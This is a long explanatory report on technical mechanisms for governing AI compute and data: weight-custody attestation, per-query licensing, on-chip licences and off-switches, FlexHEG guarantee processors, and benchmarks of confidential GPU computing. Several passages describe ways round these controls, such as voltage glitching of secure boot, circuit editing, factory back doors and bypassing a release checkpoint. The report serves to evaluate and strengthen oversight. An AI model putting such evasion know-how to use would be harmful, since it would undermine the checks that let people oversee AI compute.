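Fenoglio and Treleaven list eight limitations of their prototype, some of which would matter a great deal in a real hospital. Tokens are not tied to a project, so a researcher with permission to run an operation in one project can also run it in any other active project. They say the fix is straightforward but have not evaluated it. The prototype also keeps its signing keys on an ordinary disk and can't cancel a token before it expires.

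A larger gap is that the threat model leaves out misuse of data by someone with valid permission. The tests examined who was asking and what they asked for, but not the machine or program that would do the work, so a laboratory with a valid token could still run software that misuses the data. The hospitals would also need remote attestation.

### Releasing a model only to approved machines

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) locks a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to approved hardware. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released WCM in September 2026 for AI developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own computers. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says that WCM differs from earlier products because it "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard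 locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

The manifest is a file that identifies the encrypted weights and lists the measurements of the software allowed to serve them and the hardware evidence required. The developer signs it, as does a custodian who runs the service that holds the decryption key. To get the key, the customer's machine must pass the same kind of attestation check as the hospitals' rented machine. If everything matches the manifest, the service encrypts the key so that only the attested machine can read it. An attacker who forwards another machine's attestation therefore gets an encrypted key they can't read.

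In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explains that the key service must record in advance which manifest it accepts. Otherwise, a customer could write a lax manifest, sign it with their own keys, and present it with mathematically valid signatures.

The permission must also be renewed at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the machine must stop serving the model and erase the key. But the customer controls the power supply, the network and possibly the clock, so this rule is only as reliable as the protected software that enforces it. Siddique cautions that a change of status in a Python program doesn't prove that a production machine has wiped its memory.

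The public evidence is much thinner than the phrase "locks AI weights to approved hardware" suggests. According to Pogorelec, the downloadable demonstration runs the key service and the customer's workload in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key and synthetic attestation evidence instead of evidence from a real chip. In Siddique's own run, the service released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a modified one. All 91 cases in the test suite passed, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that would run most large models.

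OPAQUE, the vendor, says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. If so, the protocol works on real hardware when nobody is attacking it, which is plausible because its individual steps are well established. This would not show that the hardware resists a customer with physical access, and OPAQUE itself cites research on such attacks. Calling the specification a standard may also be premature, since it has not reached version 1.0 and Siddique describes the 91 tests as a self-test, not independent certification.

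### Permission for every query

The Weight Custody Manifest renews permission at intervals, whereas an earlier project, AIGovTool, checks it before every answer. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, an undated account by the company that built the tool, describes a "custodian" who owns a valuable model and a "borrower" who wants to run it but can't be trusted with the weights. The borrower starts a sealed program inside Intel's SGX, initially without the model. The program sends the custodian an attestation, receives the model over an encrypted connection, and then checks with the custodian's server before each query that the user has allowance left.

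Mithril demonstrated this with COVIDNet, a medical model. When the borrower reached the limit, the program refused further queries until the custodian granted more. When the custodian shut down its server, the program refused all queries, so the borrower can't get around the limit by blocking the connection.

The same feature makes the borrower dependent on the custodian. A hospital would lose its diagnostic model during a network failure as well as after a deliberate shutdown, and a custodian in another country could use the switch as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The allowance is also crude because it counts queries, so a trivial question uses as much of it as one that takes the model an hour. Mithril calls the tool a proof of concept and no longer maintains BlindAI, the software underneath it. The demonstration ran on a CPU, and Mithril moved to a different product to support GPUs.

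Verifiable Compute, a commercial product that the start-up EQTY Lab announced with Intel and Nvidia in December 2024, relies more on records. The company says that protected hardware signs a certificate for each step of an AI workflow, so that an auditor can trace which data and model went into a result, and that the system can halt if a required control is not met. A vendor's announcement is weaker evidence than published code, which outsiders can run and inspect.

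### Moving the decision somewhere else

Federated Computing as Code removes the shared decision service. In their December 2025 blueprint for decentralised AI, Kassem and colleagues keep the service and try to make it trustworthy. They propose running each owner's policy inside a trusted execution environment and recording the resulting decisions on a distributed ledger, a log that several organisations hold copies of and must agree on.

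In one example, a hospital lets outside researchers train on its records only if they use approved algorithms and at least one other data provider joins. Software checks both conditions. The hospital also requires non-commercial use, so the researcher uploads a project description for a trusted third party to verify. An automated system can therefore apply a rule about purpose only by relying on someone's signed judgement.

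Kassem and colleagues report no tests of the blueprint. The co-authors include people from Intel, Nvidia, Flower and Apheris, several of which make tools that already enforce site rules, each in its own way. The blueprint proposes that working groups for fields such as medical imaging write common policy templates. It is unclear whether competing suppliers would adopt these templates.

*When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It* (Das, 2026) proposes checking for approval at the point of release. It separates a "compute plane", which can be anywhere in the world, from an "authority plane", which stays under the control of whoever is entitled to decide. A foreign data centre could process European records, but before it released a dataset or sent protected content to another company's service, a checkpoint would need an approval for that particular action. To avoid a call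 to Europe for every packet, the parties would do the slow work, such as attestation and fetching the policy, in advance, so that only a quick local check remained at release.

Covering every exit is difficult. Das lists some of the ways around a checkpoint, including a second network connection, shared memory and the automatic copying of storage. The checkpoint would often be in the foreign data centre, and an operator who can read the machine's memory doesn't need an exit. The scheme therefore still needs hardware that keeps the operator out. It also doesn't resolve the legal conflict, since Das expressly declines to settle which country's law should prevail.

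The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is one independent author's proposal, expires on 14 March 2027 and is not a standard.

### Agreeing on what the words mean

All these designs assume that the parties already share a vocabulary. In the MNIST prototype, the issuer and the boundary program read the same policy file, which defines every operation and patient group. One research team wrote that file. Two hospitals would no longer need a shared online service, but they would have to agree on the file and on every later change to it.

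Work on this problem began earlier in Europe's data spaces. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Dataspace Protocol* defines how a provider publishes a catalogue of data with conditions of use, how a customer negotiates an agreement, and how the two arrange the transfer. It reached version 1.0 in July 2025, and the International Data Spaces Association lists it as a draft international standard. The protocol expresses the conditions in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard for permissions, prohibitions and duties.

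Two programs can both read ODRL and still produce different answers about what a policy allows. If one rule lets researchers open a file and another forbids contractors to open it, a researcher who is also a contractor might get access at one site but not at another. *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026) describes a working server whose developers had to use ad hoc strategies for conflicting policies because ODRL lacked a formal method of evaluation. A web standards group is now drafting one. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) also covers comparing a customer's request with a provider's policy, so that software can find a conflict before any data moves.

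Better logic will make programs agree on how rules combine, but companies will still have to agree on what "research" or "quality control" covers. The Eclipse protocol leaves such terms to each data space, and Catena-X, the car industry's data space, has written a standard list of them. Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies in Catena-X*, the documentation for its open-source software, explains that automated agreements work as long as both parties understand a term's legal meaning the same way. Companies that want individual conditions put them in a separate paper contract. Under Catena-X's *Data Exchange Governance* (2025), the digital policy can then cite the contract's number. A machine can check that the number is there, but the rule itself is in the contract, which is written for lawyers.

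Enforcement in Catena-X is mostly legal too. Its software can check a company's business number before showing it an offer, but the conditions on later use currently "aren't technically enforced" and rest on a legal framework agreement, according to Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies And Contract Definition*. The Eclipse protocol doesn't fill this gap because it covers how a transfer is negotiated and controlled, but not the transfer itself. *Enforcing ODRL policy in Data Spaces with the Eunomia DS Agent*, by Salvachúa, Muñoz and colleagues, describes software that would also route the data itself through a checking program, but lists enforcing rules on copying, onward sharing and deletion as ongoing work.

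Data spaces could run the hardest cases on protected machines. *Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data Based Trusted Data* (2026) sets out such a design for vocational education. Ordinary requests go through a policy engine, while joint modelling runs inside a trusted execution environment or uses federated learning, in which each organisation trains on its own data and shares only model updates. The customer receives only the results. This would connect an agreed policy to a technical check, but only for customers who don't need the raw data.

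| Project | What the check examines | What the parties must settle first | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Computing as Code | The requester's token and key | Names for data, actions and groups; whose keys to trust | Yes-or-no tests on handwritten digits |
| Weight Custody Manifest | The machine and its software | Approved software; who runs the key service | Public tests on synthetic evidence; hardware runs claimed by the vendor |
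| AIGovTool | The machine, then the allowance for each query | The allowance; who may switch the model off | The vendor's demonstration with one medical model |
| Verifiable Compute | Steps in an AI workflow | Required controls | The vendor's description |
| Blueprint for decentralised AI | Whatever evidence the data owner asks for | Policy templates; whose signatures count | Worked examples |
| Compute and authority planes | Each action that leaves the data centre | Who may approve which actions | One author's proposal |
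| Catena-X usage policies | The partner's identity; later use is left to contract | Standard terms and their legal meaning | Published rules and software, backed by a legal agreement |

The prototypes in the first three rows are good evidence that engineers can build the checks. Most of their parts are ordinary signatures, hashes and certificates, and they refuse the requests they should. But in each of them, a single team or vendor wrote both the policy and the software that enforced it. Catena-X has a vocabulary and rules meant for a whole industry, but it relies on contracts to make companies follow them. None of these projects shows many independent organisations agreeing on a policy that machines then enforce against them.

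Keeping a policy up to date may be harder than agreeing on it once. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the developer and custodian must approve every update to the serving software. If they are slow, the customer must choose between running old software and having no model. With ten partners, changing a term also means training staff, replacing keys and consulting lawyers at ten organisations. A convincing trial would run for a year, with several organisations writing their own policies and using software from different suppliers. It would include at least one urgent update, one partner expelled midway and one real dispute over what a term means.

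## Designs for chips that enforce rules

The Weight Custody Manifest relies on software on the customer's own machine to stop the model when permission runs out, and the customer may be able to tamper with that software. Several researchers want to move this control into the AI chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an operating licence, a signed permission that a chip needs to work and that expires unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews it. A security module on the chip checks the licence, much as commercial software checks a product key.

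A chip without a licence could stop working or just slow down. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research institute, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A smuggler with 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of 100. Ansari compares this with Intel On Demand, a product that locks some processor features until the customer has a licence for them. But Intel only has to deter customers from unlocking features without paying, which is much easier than stopping a well-funded attacker who owns the chip.

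### Turning existing counters into meters

The quickest version, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), needs only new firmware. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, a process called secure boot. It then looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence, verifies the regulator's signature, checks that the licence's allowance of clock ticks is a sensible number, and adds it to a meter. The meter counts down with every tick of the chip's clock. When it runs out, the chip looks for another licence, so an owner can store several in advance to avoid interruptions. For a chip that ticks 1.5 billion times a second, a 30-day licence would be worth about 3.9 quadrillion ticks.

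Clock ticks measure how long a chip has been running but not how much arithmetic it has done. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power. A licence could set a maximum for any of these. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter compute because the circuits already exist, but also the weakest against an attacker, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

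Secure boot is meant to keep out altered firmware, but it has a well-known weakness to voltage tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an attacker who installs modified firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On an unprotected chip, this can make the check wrongly pass. Repeating the check several times makes the attack harder.

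Even an accurate counter records only its own chip's operations. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold, would take 10,000 H100s about 29 days at 40% of their peak speed, and each chip's counter would end at $10^{21}$. The counters would show the same figure if the chips had run thousands of small, unrelated jobs that month instead. A cap on each chip therefore can't distinguish one very large training run from ordinary use unless something also records which chips were working together.

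### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks on each chip. Each block controls a small but essential piece of the normal circuitry, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right. An attacker who defeats one block gains almost nothing, because the remaining blocks would still ruin the computation.

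Whenever the chip powers on, each block starts with an allowance of zero. The block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner forwards to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit and raises its allowance. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block switches off its piece of circuitry.

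The nonce stops the owner from using a licence twice. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day. In five years the authority would sign about $3.65\times10^{13}$ licences. A 128-bit number has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is around $10^{-25}$. The authority would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second, which would require a large service that is always available. The load would multiply if several governments had to sign each licence.

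The blocks themselves are small. Petrie counts roughly 9,000 logic gates for the signature check, at four transistors per gate, and allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80\text{ billion}} = \frac{0.4\text{ billion}}{80\text{ billion}} = 0.5\%$$

This estimate comes from transistor counts, and the share of the chip's area could differ. Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that it takes extra circuitry to resist attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, the total would be only 2.5%, so the extra silicon is unlikely to rule the design out.

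The blocks' resistance to attack is much less certain. An attacker could try to rewire them with a focused ion beam, a tool for cutting and editing circuits. Petrie argues that this would take thousands of precise edits on every chip, and that the most common focused ion beam tools are too coarse for the latest chips. The blocks also contain only a public key, so there is no secret to steal.

Flaws that all the blocks share are more dangerous, because any of them could unlock every chip at once. The designers might leave a path through the chip that no block controls, somebody might break the signature scheme, or a supplier might add a back door. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip. One kind compares each licence with parts of a long stored secret instead of using cryptography. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, an attacker might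 have seen half the secret and would still need about a year of guessing to forge a licence.

### Who controls the switch

Nvidia opposes building off-switches into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent vulnerability that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. Petrie's own analysis partly supports this argument. Anyone who stole the licensing keys could run any chip without limit, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips.

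Petrie's answer is to keep backups in several places, use different keys for different batches of chips, and require several independent parties, such as governments, to cooperate on each signature. Shared control would help with the serious fear that a single government could switch off another country's data centres. It would help less with Reber's objection, because a hacker who finds a flaw in the blocks doesn't need anyone's signature. Ansari found no prototype of joint control over training runs and no settled answer to what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

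Governments could also leave out the switch and have chips only produce evidence of how their owners used them. Petrie and colleagues argue that such chips would give states no coercive power they didn't already have. Whether evidence alone could hold an agreement together depends on what a country could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. In a simple game-theoretic model that they summarise, the agreement is stable if a country that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as staying in the agreement. At those limits, if losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth about $0.75 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$, compared with 1 for staying in. A government that values winning much more would need a stronger deterrent.

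### A second processor in a sealed box

The guarantee processor introduced earlier is part of a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which would cover what a single chip's counter misses. Petrie and Aarne favour a version they call an interlock, in which all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip must pass through the guarantee processor.

Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a key to encrypt its outgoing data and sends that key, in encrypted form, only to the declared partners. Other chips can't read the data, so only the declared chips can work together. Governments could also require the processors to get an outside authority's approval for the list, which would reveal every large cluster before it started work. During the job, the processors pass along the signed receipts described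 earlier, which record the total arithmetic behind each result.

A guarantee processor can also check the AI chip by repeating a sample of its work. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100, has 192 main processing units. Redoing the work of one of them would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

Encryption adds a cost that depends on where the guarantee processor sits. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations for each byte and compare this with the $1.98\times10^{15}$ simple operations that an H100 can do in a second:

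$$\text{share of computing power} \approx \frac{75 \times \text{bytes per second}}{1.98\times10^{15}}$$

Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its main memory, at 3,000 gigabytes a second, would take the equivalent of 11% of the chip's power. Encrypting the fast links to neighbouring chips (900 gigabytes a second) would take 3%, and encrypting the connection to the wider network (128 gigabytes a second) would take 0.5%. Dedicated circuits might use less power. Because encrypting network traffic takes the least power, the network card is an attractive place for the guarantee processor. A data centre can also replace the card without waiting for a new AI chip, but data exchanged between chips in the same server can bypass it.

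The enclosure has to detect intruders before they reach the keys. One method embeds a mesh of fine wire in the walls and monitors its electrical resistance, which changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them running if the owner cuts the power. After an alarm, the enclosure erases its keys. It can also destroy the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors through it, so a false alarm could be very expensive. Cooling is also difficult, because the enclosure must let air or coolant through without letting in a probe. Nvidia's B200, for example, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

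Companies have sold enclosures like this for decades, though they were designed to protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products from IBM and Private Machines that have the top rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could break the best current enclosures, though they can't say what it would cost per device.

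That cost matters because someone who wants to train a large model needs thousands of chips. Ansari argues that breakable hardware is good enough if cheating costs companies and criminal groups more than complying, and if tampering by states leaves traces that an inspector could find, which is roughly how nuclear inspection works. Opening thousands of enclosures one at a time is implausible even for a state, so Ansari considers a back door added in the factory the more serious threat.

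Petrie and Aarne suggest guarding against such back doors by publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to buy three processors from different manufacturers and have them vote on each decision. But *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods for checking that a factory made a chip as designed and concludes that no single method gives enough protection.

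David Dalrymple's original concept for FlexHEG was a chip that would enforce agreed rules entirely by itself, so that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible for early versions, because it would require almost perfect hardware and nobody could justify that much trust in a device without years of real-world use. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would need a register of owners and locations, so owners would lose much of the privacy that the original concept would have given them.

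### Limits on networking between chips

A cruder approach is to let chips compute freely but stop them from forming large clusters. Training a model on many chips normally requires them to exchange results constantly. One proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, would limit communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. The fast links on an H100 carry 900 gigabytes a second. Small users could then work without reporting anything, because their chips would be of little use for a very large training run.

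Developers are learning to train with much less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents at ordinary internet speeds. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, combined results from its sites only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, an update for a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes. Sending it at the proposed limit would take 20 seconds, less than 1% of the 38 minutes between updates.

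The limit might slow the training of much larger models. A trillion-parameter model's update would be 2,000 gigabytes and take 33 minutes to send, nearly the whole interval. But developers could compress the update, send it while the chips keep working, or split it across many connections. It is unclear whether this kind of training can keep up with the best centralised training. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs without blocking scientific computing.

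*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed groups of chips, computing caps and licences in its plan for a global "pause button". But according to Ansari, it also warns that networking limits are becoming less useful as distributed training improves.

### Two sets of feasibility ratings

In April 2026 Ansari published the broadest comparison of these ideas. He reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026, merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and graded each by its most advanced publicly documented version. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious grade. He gave some mechanisms two grades because they come in easier and harder versions.

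| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Registers of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but with no working prototype | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
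| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Joint approval of training runs, networking limits built into chips |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A government can already inspect data centres or require cloud companies to keep records. But rival states would want evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty. That takes metering, proof of how a model was trained, and enforcement in hardware, all of which he grades "requires R&D". For a domestic regulator with cooperative companies, he suggests starting with the existing counters and saving guarantee processors in sealed enclosures for international verification.

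These mechanisms all mainly govern training, but developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more computation when it answers questions or by connecting it to software tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Commercial technology already in production supports 15 of them, but this grade covers only whether the technology exists. Ansari assessed resistance to attack separately and judged none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The ratings draw on evidence from four commercial suppliers, so they provide little information about people who run models on their own machines.

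Both sets of ratings are expert judgements made without testing attacks on any chip. For the September paper, a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and giving the other two a rating one grade more cautious. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. This agreement gives the grades some support, but seven mechanisms is a small sample, and two raters who read the same optimistic paper can make the same mistake.

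Similarly, the engineering studies do not show whether their designs can keep out an attacker. Petrie's transistor count is good evidence that the blocks would fit on a chip, and Petrie and Aarne's calculations suggest that encryption at the network card would add little overhead. To test the security of either design, somebody would have to build it and pay experts to try to break it.

### Development time and older chips

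CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms could build adequately secure hardware in 18 months to four years. Ansari, citing the same report, adds four years for the chips to become widespread. That makes 5.5 to 8 years in total, so a project that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, which they call a rough estimate, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become uncompetitive, based on Nvidia's past sales.

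These estimates assume serious work by the chip makers. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting blog post from early 2026, notes that chip companies have not led the work on tamper protection so far. It also reports that CNAS estimates four to eight years of development for hardware that can resist state-level attacks, well above the headline estimate.

FlexHEG seems to have stalled. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. According to the blog post, developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, the same month that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding, but no FlexHEG project was active by early 2026. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. Such a device can help identify what kind of work the chip is doing, but it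 doesn't control all data going in and out of a sealed enclosure, as a guarantee processor would. Two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, are working on physical protection for computing hardware, which could supply the enclosure but not the rest of the design.

Older chips would remain a problem even if new ones worked perfectly. Petrie and Aarne count a generation as displaced once it is no longer useful for training the most advanced models, but its chips still run, and better algorithms steadily increase what an owner can do with them. Manufacturers could update the firmware on older chips, with the weaknesses already described. Data centres could also fit guarantee processors to existing servers, but an attacker can detach an added part more easily than one inside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that insecure chips may have to be replaced altogether.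 Inspectors would first have to find them, and for chips sold before anyone kept a register, they would have to rely on sales records, electricity use and informants.

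## Benchmarks of confidential computing on AI chips

Guarantee processors and on-chip off-switches are still designs, but data centres can already buy AI chips with a simpler kind of protection. Nvidia's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode that extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the server's main processor to the GPU. A hospital could then use a large model on a rented GPU to analyse patients' scans without letting the operator see them. Operators are more likely to leave this mode on if it slows computation only slightly, and several teams have measured the slowdown.

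### How the processor and GPU exchange data

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a GPU exchanges data with a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine runs on an Intel or AMD processor, which stops other devices, including the GPU, from reading the machine's memory. The processor and GPU therefore exchange data through a bounce buffer, an unprotected area of memory that holds only ciphertext. The processor encrypts the data and copies it into the buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The GPU returns results the same way. The two chips agree on a new key at start-up. Each message carries a tag that reveals tampering, and both sides count messages so that an attacker cannot record one and resend it.

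The GPU computes on decrypted data, so arithmetic runs at normal speed. The delays come from moving data and commands in and out of the GPU.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. On Hopper chips such as the H100, the eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not NVLink traffic. Blackwell chips also encrypt NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine.

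Attestation has to cover both the CPU and the GPU, because a protected virtual machine could otherwise send its data to an unprotected GPU. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU check that follows much the same steps as the CPU's. In this check, Nvidia reports any revoked certificates and supplies the expected values for the GPU's driver and firmware.

Checking an Intel processor and an H200 GPU together took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. Schambach and colleagues ran the verifier on the same machine, so the check would take longer with a remote verifier. But the check usually happens only at start-up, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

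### The Blackwell study

The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Khan and colleagues ran each workload twice on one server with B200 GPUs, changing only the confidential settings of the GPU and the virtual machine. Confidential computing reduced the throughput of inference (running a trained model) by about 1 to 3% when they configured the software well, and by 30 to 40% with stock software. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential AI company, so they have an interest in reporting small losses, although they also report the large ones.

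They trace the losses to two causes. One is a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds that confidential mode adds to each command the processor gives the GPU. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and each step can take many commands. When a 9-billion-parameter model answered eight requests at once, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without confidential mode and 6.79 with it. The difference of 2.28 milliseconds is roughly the delay that 185 commands would add.

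The extra time stays the same however many requests the GPU handles in a step. If a step takes $T$ milliseconds without protection, then

$$\text{throughput lost} = \frac{2.28}{T+2.28}$$

For the batch of eight, this is 34%. Larger batches make each step longer, and Khan and colleagues expect the delay to shrink to about 15% of the original step time at the batch sizes used in production. That implies a step of about 15 milliseconds and a throughput loss of 13%. With a 50-millisecond step, the loss would be 4%. These are projections, but in a test of a different model, with 120 billion parameters, throughput loss also fell, from 2.8% with 16 simultaneous requests to 1.7% with 64.

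Software can also reduce the slowdown by sending fewer commands. In an artificial test, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent every command separately, but 1.04 times as long when it bundled them into one.

Stock software causes a further slowdown that larger batches don't fix. Khan and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. Confidential mode cut throughput by 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and by 39% with 64. Normally the GPU starts the next step while the processor collects the last token, but in confidential mode the software waited for that copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the copying to a separate worker cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. Customers can therefore avoid most of the 30 to 40% penalty, but only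 if their software includes this change.

The other slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. When GPUs combined their results, encryption lowered the transfer rate from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. If these exchanges take up a fifth of a step, encryption makes the step about 4% longer. Larger batches don't remove this slowdown, because they also increase the traffic.

The main test of confidential computing's overhead used a 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Throughput fell by 3.6% in one set of repeated runs and 2.8% in another. Using four GPUs cut the loss to 1.5% and still gave 94% of the eight-GPU speed. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and the resulting slowdown makes up a larger share of the total time when answers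 are short. The headline figure of 1 to 3% therefore applies better to a service that writes long reports than to one that gives each scan a one-word label.

Khan and colleagues also trained models on eight GPUs. They give the cost of confidential training as 10 to 13%, but their results include a higher figure:

| Training run | Step time without protection | Step time with protection | Increase |
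|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same size of model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the 24% to communication taking a larger share of a shorter step. But even without protection, the 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting an H100's fast links would use the equivalent of 3% of its computing power. That estimate counted only arithmetic, and the training results suggest that waiting for data matters more than the arithmetic.

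### Other tests from 2026

Nvidia tested a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 chips, a later version of Blackwell, using a version of SGLang modified for confidential mode. Throughput fell by 1 to 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%, across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, though Nvidia advertises "98% of performance". Both Nvidia and Confidential.ai have a commercial interest in good results, but they got similar results with different models, and outsiders can repeat the tests on rented machines.

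Losses were higher in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, a July 2026 study by Wang, Waqas and Smith, engineers at Mozilla's Anonym. They rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and Intel's TDX, the processor feature that protects the virtual machine. They tested Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion).

In one test, requests arrived at a fixed rate of ten a second for Mistral and five for Qwen. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the protected speed. The losses are 15% and 17% of the unprotected speed, the baseline Khan and colleagues use. The request rates were far too high for one GPU. Mistral completed only about 1.5 requests a second in the other test, so the fixed-rate test in effect measured the machine's maximum output with a long queue.

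The other test kept a set number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished. In confidential mode, Qwen's throughput peaked at 0.84 requests a second with 32 simultaneous requests. Without confidential mode, throughput kept rising until about 40 simultaneous requests, when it reached 1.01 requests a second. At 32 simultaneous requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. A modest loss of capacity can therefore cause long delays on a nearly full machine. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 to 25% spare capacity and then testing with real traffic.

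The tests did not measure which operations caused the slowdown, so it is unclear how much of the lost speed better software could recover. They were also run with Secure Boot, the signature check at start-up, turned off. The speed figures are still useful, but a policy might not allow a machine in that configuration.

### How to read the older figures

In *EnclaveX*, Schambach and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, a Hopper chip with more memory. They report a throughput overhead of 63% for the smallest batch and 35% for a batch of 64. This fits the fixed-delay explanation, because a small model on a fast chip has short steps.

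Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the largest slowdowns, in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. On four GPUs, training with confidential computing took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest language model. On eight GPUs, the average was 16 times and the worst case 82 times. But Nvidia had not released the drivers that this kind of training needed, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption routines to imitate them.

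In their set-up, each GPU encrypted or decrypted data at every stage of an exchange. With $n$ GPUs and $k$ exchanges per training step, the number of these operations was

$$4k(n-1)$$

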